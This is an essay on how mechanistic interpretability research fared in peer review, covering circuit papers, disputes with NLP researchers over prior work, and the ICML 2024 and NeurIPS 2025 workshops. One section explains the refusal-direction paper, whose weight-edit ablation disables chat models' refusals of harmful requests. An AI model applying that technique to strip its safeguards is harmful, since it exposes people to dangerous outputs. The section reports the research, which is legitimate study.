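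Anyone could have run the forum user's test in 2022. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* looked at the full distribution of scores instead of the average and found that the errors depended on the names. When one of the names was "Lisa", the model did not really perform the task. The failure rate of 1.3% is small and does not refute the circuit, but the dependence on names is the sort of pattern that an average hides, and it supports the anonymous reviewer's complaint.

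The third test is the most favorable. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the model on prompts where the circuit's supposed algorithm should fail, including some that repeat both names. The model often succeeded anyway, using the same components in a way the original explanation had not predicted. So the circuit was more general than a skeptic might have expected, but the description of what it does was too simple.

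McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) answered the single-task objection in *Copy Suppression* by studying one attention head in GPT-2 small across the kind of text the model was trained on. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head lowers that word's score, which stops the model from copying too readily. *Copy Suppression* attributes 76.9% of the head's impact to this mechanism. The mechanism also explains why a few heads in the earlier circuit consistently pushed the model toward the wrong name. On that task the word to copy is the right answer, so a head that is useful in general looks harmful.

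*Copy Suppression* shows how little outsiders can infer about how a paper fared in review. The October 2023 preprint is marked "Under review", and the NeurIPS 2023 website also lists the paper. NeurIPS had already announced its main decisions by October, so the listing probably refers to a workshop. Neither record shows that a conference rejected the paper.

The ICLR cases have a similar limit because the conference accepted both papers. The circuit paper shows that a reviewer can improve good work, but not how often reviewers stopped bad work or rejected good work because they misunderstood it.

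### Novelty and the refusal paper

By 2024 the field had moved on to larger models, and authors had to explain more carefully what was new. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined why chat models decline harmful requests. They tested 13 open models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters, several hundred times as many as GPT-2 small.

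A "direction" here is a particular pattern in the model's internal values. The authors looked for one that distinguishes harmful instructions from harmless ones. If r is that direction, scaled to length one, and x is the list of internal values at some point in the network, then

x′ = x − (r · x) r

is the same list with the pattern removed. When the authors did this throughout a model, it stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the pattern on a harmless request, the model refused it. They could also make the first change permanent by editing the model's weights, which disabled refusal with little effect on its other abilities.

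Arditi and colleagues previewed their work in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and released the preprint in June 2024. They also presented it at the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML that summer, and NeurIPS accepted it for its main conference in December.

Nanda, a co-author, later used the paper in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* as an example of how hard it can be to explain novelty. Nanda points out that researchers already knew that models represent many concepts as directions and that further training could remove a model's refusals. Others had also looked for a refusal direction, with less convincing results. The team could claim a much larger effect, on more models, for a concept people cared about. It could also claim one of the first practical uses of interpretability, though Nanda noted that the use was "not quite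 for safety".

A reviewer who looked only for a new idea could have dismissed the paper on this basis. Its main strength was that it did something familiar more rigorously. Nanda thinks reviewers generally undervalue such work. If one paper makes a preliminary, shaky case for a claim, establishing it properly can look like a minor follow-up, even though it gives other researchers something solid to build on. Nanda also thinks the emphasis on novelty encourages ambitious but shaky claims. Nanda would count large replications, informative negative results and careful failed replications as novel because they change what people should believe, but does not expect many reviewers to agree.

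Nanda accepts part of the case for novelty. If a standard method works in a standard setting, as everyone expected, readers learn very little from the result.

### Whether reviewers knew the subject

Krueger's critics had predicted that reviewers without expertise would be unable to help. The ICLR 2023 submission form partly supports their premise that reviewers would lack expertise. Authors had to pick the closest subject area, and the public page for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) lists "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", a category that also covered fairness, privacy and AI safety. An expert on privacy law or biased hiring software could have matched that category without any experience of circuit analysis.

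But the critics' conclusion does not follow. Nobody outside the conference knows whether jy1a was a specialist. The most useful objection was that "completes the sentence with Mary" and "prefers Mary to John" are different claims, and any careful reader who understands how language models produce words could notice that. Insiders may be worse at noticing it, because they already know what was meant. The objection about averages takes some statistical sense, which many machine learning researchers have.

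Specialist knowledge matters more for catching mistakes like the faulty averages in the early circuit experiments. A reviewer has to consider what information a replacement value still contains, and researchers were only just learning to do this in 2022. A conference could not have found many reviewers with that experience, whatever categories it used.

Earlier forum posts about the papers also weakened double-blind review. Nanda and his coauthors certified that their grokking submission contained no web address that could identify them, but Nanda's forum post on the same work was already public. Reviewers who followed the field would probably have recognized the work, so those best able to judge the methods were also the most likely to know who had written the paper.

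### Nanda's advice and a reply to it

Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers and gives students two rather different kinds of advice. The advice on writing is mostly about rigor. A paper should make one to three specific claims, and its authors should assume they have made a mistake and look for it. Nanda recommends reproducing the most important experiments in a different way before writing anything, because many published papers are "basically false or wildly misleading". Authors should also say which results they predicted and which they explained afterwards, and show randomly chosen examples next to the most striking ones.

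Nanda tells first-time authors not to take rejection personally, because peer review is close to a random number generator. That overstates the randomness found in the NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees agreed more often than chance, but it is reasonable advice for a disappointed student whose paper was near the borderline.

Nanda then suggests sorting every complaint into misunderstandings, disagreements, presentation problems and technical problems, and dealing with the important ones first. Promises do little to persuade reviewers, who assume that authors will say anything to get a paper accepted. New experiments are more convincing, and a long list of specific changes at least shows effort when the complaints are about the writing. If a reviewer is hostile and unreasonable, the authors should write for the area chair instead. They should quote the friendlier reviewers on the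 paper's strengths, ideally in words the area chair can paste into a recommendation, and politely point out where those reviewers contradict the hostile one.

This is probably good advice for getting a paper accepted, but it also makes a published rebuttal partly advocacy. Its new experiments deserve more weight than its summary of what reviewers liked. Nanda considers the effort more worthwhile at ICLR, where authors can upload a revised paper and scores tend to change more. Since ICLR's reviews stay online, even authors who expect a rejection have a reason to answer unfair criticism.

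Nanda prefers to do whatever research has the most scientific value and "shoe-horn it into a peer review friendly lens at the end". Nanda acknowledges being fortunate to be able to do this, since publications matter a great deal to people early in their careers.

Ryan Marcus takes nearly the opposite view in *How not to complain about peer review*. Marcus, who works on data systems at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that researchers are wrong to think of the science as their contribution and the paper as just a way to deliver it. He considers the paper itself the contribution, because it is all that readers get. If three knowledgeable peers all miss the main result, he argues, the authors have not yet communicated it. Marcus accepts that reviewers can be careless, unfair or random, but thinks that blaming them rarely helps and that authors who expect recognition are obliged to make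 their work accessible.

Marcus and Nanda disagree less about writing than this suggests. Nanda also tells authors to define their terms because readers have less context than they think, and says that reviewers who call a paper badly written are often right. They disagree about when to think of outsiders. Marcus sees explaining the work to peers as part of doing it, whereas Nanda treats fitting it to peer review as a final step that some projects can skip.

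The circuit paper offers some evidence for each of them. Its first definition of the task misdescribed the experiments, and an attentive outsider made the authors say what they meant, much as Marcus would hope. But a commenter on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification* who admired the circuit paper found it hard to read and usually sent people elsewhere to learn its techniques. The commenter guessed that trying to conform to peer review had hurt the paper.

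## The dispute with language-processing researchers over prior work

The ICLR 2023 papers introduced many machine learning reviewers to circuits. But researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, had been studying the internals of language models for years and had their own venues for reviewing such work. When mechanistic interpretability researchers moved from image models to language models, some NLP researchers recognized their own methods under new names and complained in public.

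### The venues that already existed

The main professional body in NLP is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs an annual conference of the same name and several related ones. In October 2018, three researchers organized the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on what neural networks learn about language. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) reports that it received 75 submissions and that more than 600 people signed up. Two months after the workshop, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) surveyed the research that had already accumulated.

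BlackboxNLP is stricter than most workshops. The rules of BlackboxNLP (2020) required double-blind review for full papers, which appeared in permanent proceedings. Authors could instead submit a two-page abstract, which did not have to be anonymous, and still publish the work elsewhere.

In 2020 the ACL conference added four new tracks, including one on interpreting and analyzing models. The proceedings, *The 58th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2020), list Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Yonatan Belinkov among the track's area chairs, so specialists handled these papers. Three years later, the grokking paper had to go under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning" at ICLR.

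### Attention: a critique and a reply

NLP researchers had also argued in print about what counts as an explanation. Their best-known exchange concerned attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some words more weight than others. In a simple text classifier, the network combines the words as

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ,

where hᵢ is the network's representation of word i, αᵢ is the weight on that word, and the weights add up to one. The prediction depends on c. Many papers highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for the prediction.

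Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients, which estimate how much the prediction would change if the word's representation changed slightly. The results often differed. Then, keeping the rest of the trained network fixed, they often found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. Suppose a network rates a film review as positive and puts most of its weight on "brilliant". If that weight could move to "performances" without affecting the rating, a reader would learn little from seeing "brilliant" highlighted. This can happen because each hᵢ in such a network already contains information about the surrounding words.

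Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention can provide one explanation without providing the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace, in searching for alternative weights, had treated each weight as a number they could set freely, when a real network computes its weights from parameters it learned in training and might never produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore proposed testing a set of attention weights by passing it to a much simpler network and measuring how well that network performs. The weights from ordinary training worked more reliably than the artificial alternatives, so they contained information about which words matter for the task.

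The exchange settled less than the titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a picture of attention weights is not enough evidence for an explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this does not make the weights useless. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises researchers to be extremely careful when drawing conclusions from attention weights. People still use the weights, sometimes with an extra test. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) discusses the exchange, then tests its own explanations by deleting the sentences with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes.

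The two sides also disagreed about what an explanation is. Later researchers distinguished faithful explanations, which describe what the model computes, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. An attention map, for example, can convince people without describing what the model computes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about weights the network would never produce resembles a worry in mechanistic interpretability that activation patching puts a model into a state that no ordinary text would cause. Major NLP conferences published both the original critique of a popular method and Wiegreffe and Pinter's critique of it in 2019, and Jain and Wiegreffe gave a joint talk on the question in 2023.

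### Two communities and four meanings

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that "mechanistic interpretability" has come to mean four different things.

| Meaning | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Research by people from the mechanistic interpretability community |
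| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

A 2019 ACL paper that tested the causal role of attention heads in translation counts as mechanistic interpretability under the first definition. The third definition excludes it because its authors belonged to the NLP community. Saphra and Wiegreffe found this inconsistency in a popular guide that Neel Nanda wrote in 2022. Nanda counted activation patching as part of the field but excluded the paper he credited with the technique.

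They explain the split as a historical accident. When Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, most machine learning researchers thought of images first. Saphra had found that ICML papers that year cited the leading computer vision conference more than three times as often as any ACL conference. For image models, studying circuits was a real departure from the usual saliency methods. But NLP researchers were already examining individual neurons, attention heads and layers. When the Circuits researchers turned to language in 2021, they entered a field with similar goals and methods.

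Many later mechanistic interpretability researchers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they were worried about catastrophic risks from AI. They learned the subject from forums and from each other. The reading lists in popular tutorials started with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could follow one carefully and never encounter the BlackboxNLP workshop.

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe this dispute from the NLP side. Both reviewed papers for BlackboxNLP in 2023, and Wiegreffe co-wrote the reply about attention. They still credit the newcomers with most of the field's new popularity. They also think NLP researchers adopted the label "mechanistic" partly because it attracted students and grants.

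### The charge of reinvention

Most of the public complaints appeared on social media in 2023. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher at MIT, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's internal values. Belinkov praised a paper on reading and controlling language models through their internal representations, but complained that it ignored about five years of relevant research. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that others had already published many of the claims in a post on sparse autoencoders.

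The complaints were partly about credit, but NLP researchers had also learned from their mistakes with probes. A probe can succeed because its classifier has learned the task, even if the model does not represent the property in any useful way. In some badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. NLP researchers responded with control tasks and simpler probes. Someone who reinvented probing without reading this work could easily repeat the same mistakes.

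Nanda's guide traced activation patching, the field's standard test, to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point to two groups that applied it to neural networks in peer-reviewed work in 2020. Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in language models and published at NeurIPS. Atticus Geiger and colleagues published their version at BlackboxNLP, a workshop that many newcomers did not know about.

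### Casper's critique from within AI safety

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, made the argument at greater length in *EIS V*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum. Casper wrote that safety researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of work, and had often heard people in the community advise junior researchers to start projects without spending much time on the literature. In a survey of interpretability that Casper co-wrote, only one of 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four drew heavily on work by safety researchers.

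Casper's most detailed example is superposition, the overlapping of features. Machine learning researchers had studied the "entanglement" of representations since at least 2012, and a 2016 paper on word meanings had already used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition". *Zoom In* mentioned the entanglement literature without citing any of it. Casper thought the new vocabulary had left two groups working separately on the same problem. The difference in terms also makes reviewing harder, since a search for "superposition" may not find papers about "entanglement".

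The example is good evidence of poor citation but weaker evidence that the later work was redundant. *Toy Models of Superposition* went beyond observing that representations are entangled and worked out when a network will represent more features than it has dimensions and how it arranges them. Casper acknowledged that this paper discussed earlier research much more thoroughly.

Another example was "contrast-consistent search", a method for detecting when a model says something false. Casper considered it a kind of probing and noted that the paper called its classifier a probe without discussing the probing literature, but described this objection as a nitpick. Casper also made a more ambitious argument, comparing explaining a circuit to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to match a given behavior. Program synthesis is known to be very hard on large problems, so Casper expected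 circuit research to struggle beyond toy examples too.

Readers disagreed about how much of this was reinvention. One thought the link to program synthesis was possible but far from obvious, and that calling it reinvention was far too strong. Another defended reinvention as valuable but gave little argument. A third offered causal scrubbing as another example. This stricter test, which researchers later applied to the "Mary" and "John" circuit, seemed closely related to work on causal abstraction, in which Geiger and colleagues test whether a simple causal model correctly summarizes what a network does.

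### What the newcomers could say in reply

The best reply is that the newcomers tested their explanations more thoroughly. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept part of this. They write that mechanistic researchers who present attention patterns more often confirm them with causal experiments, and that few of the early NLP proposals about individual neurons were causal by design. They also say that Anthropic's work on induction heads went beyond earlier research. Induction heads let a model continue a repeated sequence, so that after "ABABA" it predicts "B". Earlier papers had described what single heads do, and Anthropic's researchers explained how pairs of heads work together. But the reply is limited because NLP researchers also had causal tests, as the 2020 papers on patching show, though they used them less routinely.

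The two groups also had different aims. Many NLP researchers wanted to know whether models learn grammar and other linguistic structure, while safety researchers hoped to reverse-engineer a model completely enough to notice dangerous behavior. These aims explain why they chose different problems, but do not excuse them from citing a method they both used.

Another reply is that ACL's own rules gave researchers who wanted to share results immediately a good reason to avoid it. Until 2024, authors could not post or update a preprint under their own names from one month before the submission deadline until the decision. ACL defined a preprint as any unrefereed paper posted online, which probably covered a detailed forum post. NeurIPS had no such restriction. Even Michael Saxon, who criticized people for ignoring the ACL literature, blamed the policy for driving away junior researchers.

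ACL's rule restricting preprints is only a partial excuse. Authors could post a preprint before the restricted period began, and BlackboxNLP accepted abstracts that were not anonymous. More importantly, the rule applied to submissions and did not stop anyone from reading ACL papers, which are free online.

ACL (2024) dropped the restriction on January 12, 2024, starting with the conference's February deadline. Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, in *The Double Bind* (2026), tracked preprints for 47,000 publications and analyzed 1,900 reviews. By 2025, elite institutions were posting preprints of 52% of their papers, compared with 36% elsewhere, and reviewers who knew the authors' identities gave higher scores to papers from elite institutions. The old rule had made things harder for researchers used to publishing on forums, but it had also given less famous authors some protection.

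### The 2023 panel

BlackboxNLP's organizers tried to bring the groups together at their December 2023 meeting in Singapore. Belinkov had already asked for submissions on social media, arguing that shared conferences would help the field even if people disagreed about methods. The organizers listed mechanistic interpretability as a topic and invited mechanistic researchers to join an hour-long panel at the end of the day, where participants discussed the divide.

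On the panel, Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers had begun submitting to general machine learning conferences but had not made the same effort with specialized NLP venues. Nanda did not concede that their results were old. Nanda was a partial exception, since the BlackboxNLP proceedings, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2023), list a paper by Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg as one of only two submitted papers presented as talks that morning.

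The workshop accepted 29 full papers and 17 abstracts from 66 submissions, or about 70%. A mechanistic interpretability researcher with a solid result would have had a good chance of acceptance and received reviews from people who knew the earlier work.

### Would better-informed reviewers have decided differently?

In some of the disputed cases, conference reviewers had no chance to object, because Ravfogel was complaining about a post and Belinkov about a paper that was then a preprint. The authors had failed either to show their drafts to anyone who knew the NLP literature or to act on the advice.

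How much it matters that a submitted paper overlooked prior work depends on what it claimed was new. An informed reviewer would have objected to a paper that presented a probe as a new kind of tool. ACL's policy requires authors to cite all relevant refereed work, and omissions can count against a submission. Authors are more easily excused for missing preprints, especially recent or little-known ones. The policy therefore favored NLP researchers, whose work was mostly refereed, over people who had published on forums, since an NLP researcher could be excused for missing a circuit described only in a blog post.

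The two ICLR 2023 papers would probably have withstood objections about prior work. Patching was not new, but the papers' main claims were explanations of particular behaviors and did not depend on the tools being new.

Reviewers who knew the earlier language-processing research would probably have changed the text of papers more often than the decisions, by asking for citations, narrower claims and comparisons with older methods. They would have changed the decision on some borderline papers, given how often NeurIPS committees disagreed. But a reviewer tired of seeing probing reinvented might also have rejected a paper that had improved it.

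Their knowledge would have been more useful for judging whether results were correct. A reviewer who remembered that badly designed probes seemed to work on random representations would ask for a test on random representations. One who remembered the attention exchange would ask whether an intervention had created conditions that never occur when the model runs normally. These requests can expose a false result, whereas a missing citation usually has no bearing on whether the result is correct.

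### How far the communities had merged

Researchers from the two groups were working together regularly by 2024. The 2024 BlackboxNLP proceedings include Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large public collection of sparse autoencoders, and a paper by a team including Nanda and Geiger on how models represent sentiment. Saphra and Geiger were panelists at the ICML 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Yet at BlackboxNLP that November, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that mechanistic researchers still "rarely attend" NLP venues. Both can be true, since a few well-known teams can submit papers while most of their colleagues go elsewhere.

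The overlap grew in 2025. Sharkey and colleagues' list of the field's open problems had coauthors from companies, safety organizations and academia, including Casper, Nanda and Geiger. That August, Anthropic and Goodfire organized a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the next five years of interpretability. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who had worked with Geiger on the 2020 patching paper, wrote a discussion paper for the meeting. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) treats academic and industry researchers as one field facing the same outside skeptics.

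Submission rules no longer keep the groups apart either. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) allows preprints at any time and lets authors submit a paper to another venue simultaneously if that venue agrees. By 2026, the communities largely shared methods and vocabulary and collaborated to a fair extent, but their publication venues overlapped less. Mechanistic researchers still tended to prefer machine learning conferences and had started their own workshops there, so whether a paper reached a reviewer who knew the older NLP work still depended partly on where its authors submitted it.

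## The workshops at ICML 2024 and NeurIPS 2025

Mechanistic interpretability had its own one-day workshop at ICML in Vienna in July 2024 and a second at NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025. Authors could now submit to a workshop at a general machine learning conference and still expect reviewers who understood activation patching and how it could go wrong.

### The rules in Vienna

Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan, Atticus Geiger, Fazl Barez of Oxford, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, Kayo Yin of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT organized the first workshop. They wrote on the website of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) that they wanted to bring together industry and academic researchers, who were working in fairly separate groups with slightly different notation and terms. Their discussion questions included which tests of an explanation the field should adopt, whether its popular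 methods suffered from illusions nobody had noticed yet, and whether interpretability could beat simpler techniques in a fair comparison.

Authors could submit a short paper of up to four pages or a long one of up to eight, with appendices of any length that reviewers did not have to read. Review was double-blind and the workshop was non-archival. Authors could submit work under review elsewhere, but not work that a conference or journal had already accepted. The deadline was May 29 and authors heard back on June 23, with no rebuttal stage listed in between. A reviewer who found an error could therefore reject the paper or mention the error in a review, but had no later exchange in which to insist on a correction. The anonymous reviewer of the paper on the "Mary" and "John" circuit did have such an exchange at ICLR, and used it to insist on a correction.

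*An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports that the workshop received 143 submissions and accepted 93 (65%). That is close to BlackboxNLP's rate in 2023 and more than twice the usual rate at the main conferences, so acceptance alone was a fairly weak signal of quality. The organizers made finer distinctions by choosing some papers for talks and awarding prizes.

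### Novelty and the prize papers

The organizers listed three criteria for judging submissions: originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance to the workshop's topics. They also said they would welcome rigorous negative results, open-source software, models and datasets, coding tutorials, clear explanations of difficult ideas, and position papers.

The criteria suit some of these contributions poorly. A good tutorial is not meant to be original, and a software library may not contain an experiment to assess. A negative result is arguably original if it overturns something people believed, but a reviewer could also mark it down for applying an old method to an old question. The published criteria did not address these cases, so a lot depended on how generously each reviewer interpreted "novelty".

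Five papers won prizes. The top three came with $1,000, $500 and $250.

| Prize | Paper | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| First | *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* | Proposed that models arrange related concepts, such as "animal" and "mammal", in regular geometric patterns, and checked this on hundreds of concepts |
| Second | *InversionView* | Trained a second network to generate inputs that produce nearly the same internal value, so that a researcher can see what those inputs have in common |
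| Third | *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* | Devised statistical tests of whether a claimed circuit has the properties a circuit should have |
| Honorable mention | *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* | Argued that methods such as patching overlook some causes and can mislead researchers about chains of causes |
| Honorable mention | *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* | Scored sparse autoencoders on models of chess and Othello, where the state of the board gives a known right answer |

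The two highest prizes went to a new theory and a new method, and the other three went to papers about how to tell whether the field's methods work. No software, tutorial or failed replication won a prize. *Missed Causes* came closest to the less standard work that the organizers had invited, since it is mostly a conceptual argument. Aaron Mueller wrote it alone, and only about 9% of submissions had a single author. Nanda has complained that reviewers undervalue rigor, but this workshop of specialists gave three of its five prizes to papers about the quality of evidence, though five prizes are too few to establish what the judges preferred in general.

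### Testing whether a circuit is a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing*, by Claudia Shi and colleagues, addresses how to tell whether a circuit's score is meaningful, which individual circuit papers had each handled in their own way. If a proposed circuit recovers 87% of a model's performance on a task, the finding means little when random subsets of the same size recover 80%, but a great deal when they recover 5%. The random subsets serve as a null model, a case where there should be nothing to find.

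The authors started from three properties that an ideal circuit should have. It should perform as well as the full model, the model should lose the ability when someone disables the circuit, and the circuit should contain nothing redundant. They then turned each property into a statistical test. For the first, they compared the circuit's score s_C with the model's score s_M on each input and asked whether

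|P(s_C > s_M) − ½| < ε,

where P is the probability over inputs and ε is a small tolerance. In words, the circuit should beat the full model about half the time. For the second, what remains of the model after removing the circuit should produce results unrelated to the original model's. For the third, every connection in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant connection that the researchers add at random.

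These standards are demanding, so the paper also includes two looser tests. One compares the circuit's performance with that of random circuits, and the other compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing random parts of the network.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic, meaning that someone had written the algorithm directly into a small transformer. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models, including the "Mary" and "John" circuit. The synthetic circuits had the ideal properties, while the discovered ones had them to varying degrees. The synthetic results show that the tests can recognize a real circuit. Without them, a defender of a discovered circuit could argue that no circuit would pass.

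The first test has the weakness that the anonymous ICLR reviewer saw in averages. A circuit that scores above the model on half the prompts and below it on the rest will pass, however large the errors are. The tests also check only which components belong to the circuit, so a circuit could pass all of them even if the explanation of what each attention head does is wrong.

### What patching can miss

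*Missed Causes* questions the reasoning behind patching. When researchers change a component and see the output change, they conclude that the component was a cause. This inference follows a theory of causation that the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1973, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Philosophers have long known of cases where the theory gives odd answers, and Mueller argued that such cases are common in neural networks.

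*Review on causality for mechanistic interpretability in ICML 2024*, a reader's notes on the workshop, covers the two main problems. The first is overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the effect. For example, two people throw balls at a wine glass and it breaks. If either person had not thrown, the other's ball would still have broken the glass, so by the simple test neither throw caused it to break.

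The same thing can happen with two attention heads that each supply the right answer. Patching either one alone changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher has to patch both at once to see that they matter. The "Mary" and "John" team had encountered a similar problem when they disabled one head and another took over.

Testing combinations of components soon takes a lot of compute. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and current models are far larger. Researchers therefore usually test components one at a time or choose groups by judgment. Reviewers should be skeptical of claims that a component plays no role when the evidence is that patching it alone had no effect.

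The second problem is that when one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first does not always cause the third. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. The boulder did not cause the hiker's survival. Circuit diagrams can lead readers to infer that an early component causes the output, since they show arrows from one component to the next and from there to the output. In the notes' example, a network's circle detector activates a detector for dogs' noses, which leads to the label "dog", but the label may still depend only weakly on the circle detector.

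The notes also give two conditions under which a chain from A through B to C does hold: A must be able to bring about every value B can take, and every causal path from A to C must pass through B. Transformers routinely break the second condition. Each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers can read, so A can usually affect C without going through B. An author who wants to claim that the first component in a diagram affects the output needs to test that effect directly.

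Reviewers can use Mueller's argument to decide which extra experiment to request. It does not show that any particular published circuit is wrong, and causal tests remain better evidence than correlations. A reviewer must know patching well to appreciate either problem, so the paper probably had a better audience at this workshop than it would have in the general reviewer pool at a large conference.

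### Where the papers went next

Four of the five prize papers later reached a main conference. ICLR 2025 accepted the geometry paper as an oral presentation. NeurIPS 2024 accepted *Hypothesis Testing*, the board-game paper and *InversionView*. *InversionView* is by Xinting Huang, Madhur Panwar, Navin Goyal and Michael Hahn, according to Saarland University's *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024). NeurIPS 2024 also accepted the paper on refusal, which was at the workshop but did not win a prize. *Missed Causes* seems to have remained a workshop paper and preprint.

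The dates mostly rule out the possibility that the workshop helped these papers get into NeurIPS. The NeurIPS deadline that year was May 22, a week before the workshop deadline, so the authors had submitted to NeurIPS before any workshop reviewer could read their work. They could still use the workshop's comments in their rebuttals that summer or in the final version. The geometry paper could benefit more from the comments, since the ICLR deadline was not until October.

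The conferences' decisions suggest that the workshop's judges and ordinary conference reviewers agreed about which papers were strong. This is mild evidence at best, because prize winners are the papers most likely to succeed anywhere and are a poor guide to the other 88.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) set its deadline for August 22, 2025, and invited papers that were already under review for NeurIPS. NeurIPS announced its decisions on September 18. At least some authors had their workshop decisions by September 22, when *Mechinterp Spotlight* (2025) announced that a paper its author wrote with Jeremias Ferrao, Matthijs van der Lende and Clement Neo would be a spotlight. The deadline for ICLR 2026 was September 24. Authors whom NeurIPS had rejected could in principle use both sets of reviews before submitting again, but they had almost no time for new experiments.

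Because of this overlap, a paper that appeared at both the 2025 workshop and a main conference did not necessarily start as a workshop paper. Some authors were showing finished work to specialists. In 2026 the organizers went further and invited papers that the main conference had already accepted. The 2024 rules had excluded such papers.

### San Diego

The second workshop received 320 submissions, more than twice as many as the first, and the third received 801. Five of the original organizers returned. The program on the NeurIPS website also lists several new ones, including two who had found fault with interpretability research. Sarah Wiegreffe had criticized the community for overlooking earlier research on language models, and Julius Adebayo had shown in 2018 that some saliency maps look much the same after the network's weights are randomized.

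The page limits were four for short papers and nine for long ones. In the call for papers (2025), the organizers asked authors to argue convincingly that their work "further[s] the field", which the call defined as improving people's ability to understand neural networks by using their internal states. The 2024 call had used similar words for submissions that did not fit any of its topics, but in 2025 this test applied to all submissions.

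Useful but unoriginal work fares better under the new test. A replication that overturned a popular result would clearly pass, and so might a good library. But reviewers must also decide what the field needs, and by December 2025 leading researchers disagreed about that. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, had just announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and toward problems where it could measure practical progress. A reviewer who shared this view might see little point in a detailed account of one small circuit, while one who still hoped for complete reverse-engineering might dismiss a useful safety monitor because it explained nothing.

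This disagreement was a main subject of the day. *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a blog post by an employee of the research company Timaeus, says the main talks either discussed the field's recent difficulties or proposed ways forward. The writer found them very interesting but "not the most uplifting vision". Two talks mentioned singular learning theory, the mathematical approach that Timaeus pursues, as an example of the ambitious kind of research. The organizers later built the 2026 workshop's program around the same debate. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, puts attendance in San Diego at over 600.

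The website of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) lists three keynote speakers: Chris Olah, Been Kim of Google DeepMind, and Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of the AI research organization Transluce. *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a post by a participant, lists Olah's account of Anthropic's interpretability research and Kim's 15-minute summary of 15 years of interpretability among the best talks of the conference.

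That participant presented three papers at the workshop. One explained adversarial examples as attacks on the interference between features in superposition, combining two ideas that Distill and Anthropic had published separately. Another studied how correlations in data affect the arrangement of overlapping features. The third introduced a benchmark for methods that write fluent text to activate a chosen feature in a model.

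The Timaeus employee found the main conference much less useful for this kind of work. It had 29,000 attendees, but the employee counted perhaps half a dozen posters on AI safety, under a heading about social applications, and concluded that anyone with a specialized interest in AI should look to the workshops and side events. The count is a visitor's rough impression, and many interpretability papers are not about safety.

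### Who reviewed the papers

NeurIPS (2025) advised people proposing workshops to plan for three reviews per paper and no more than three papers per reviewer. By that standard, 320 submissions require 960 reviews and at least 320 reviewers. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that the field had about 50 full-time positions. Even if the field had since grown several times over, established specialists could not have supplied all the reviews.

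In August 2025, the organizers invited anyone who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper to volunteer as a reviewer by filling in a form. They did not say that the paper had to be published in a conference or journal. Other workshops recruited reviewers in a similar way. The organizers of MINT, a 2024 workshop on intervening in the internals of large models, let people nominate themselves and expected each reviewer to take two or three papers.

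A clear advantage of this approach is that reviewers who have run patching experiments have probably made some of the usual mistakes and know where to look for them. A reviewer who had chosen replacement values for an experiment might well have asked about the faulty averages in the early "Mary" and "John" experiments. Such a reviewer is also more likely to notice that a new method closely resembles one from a forum post.

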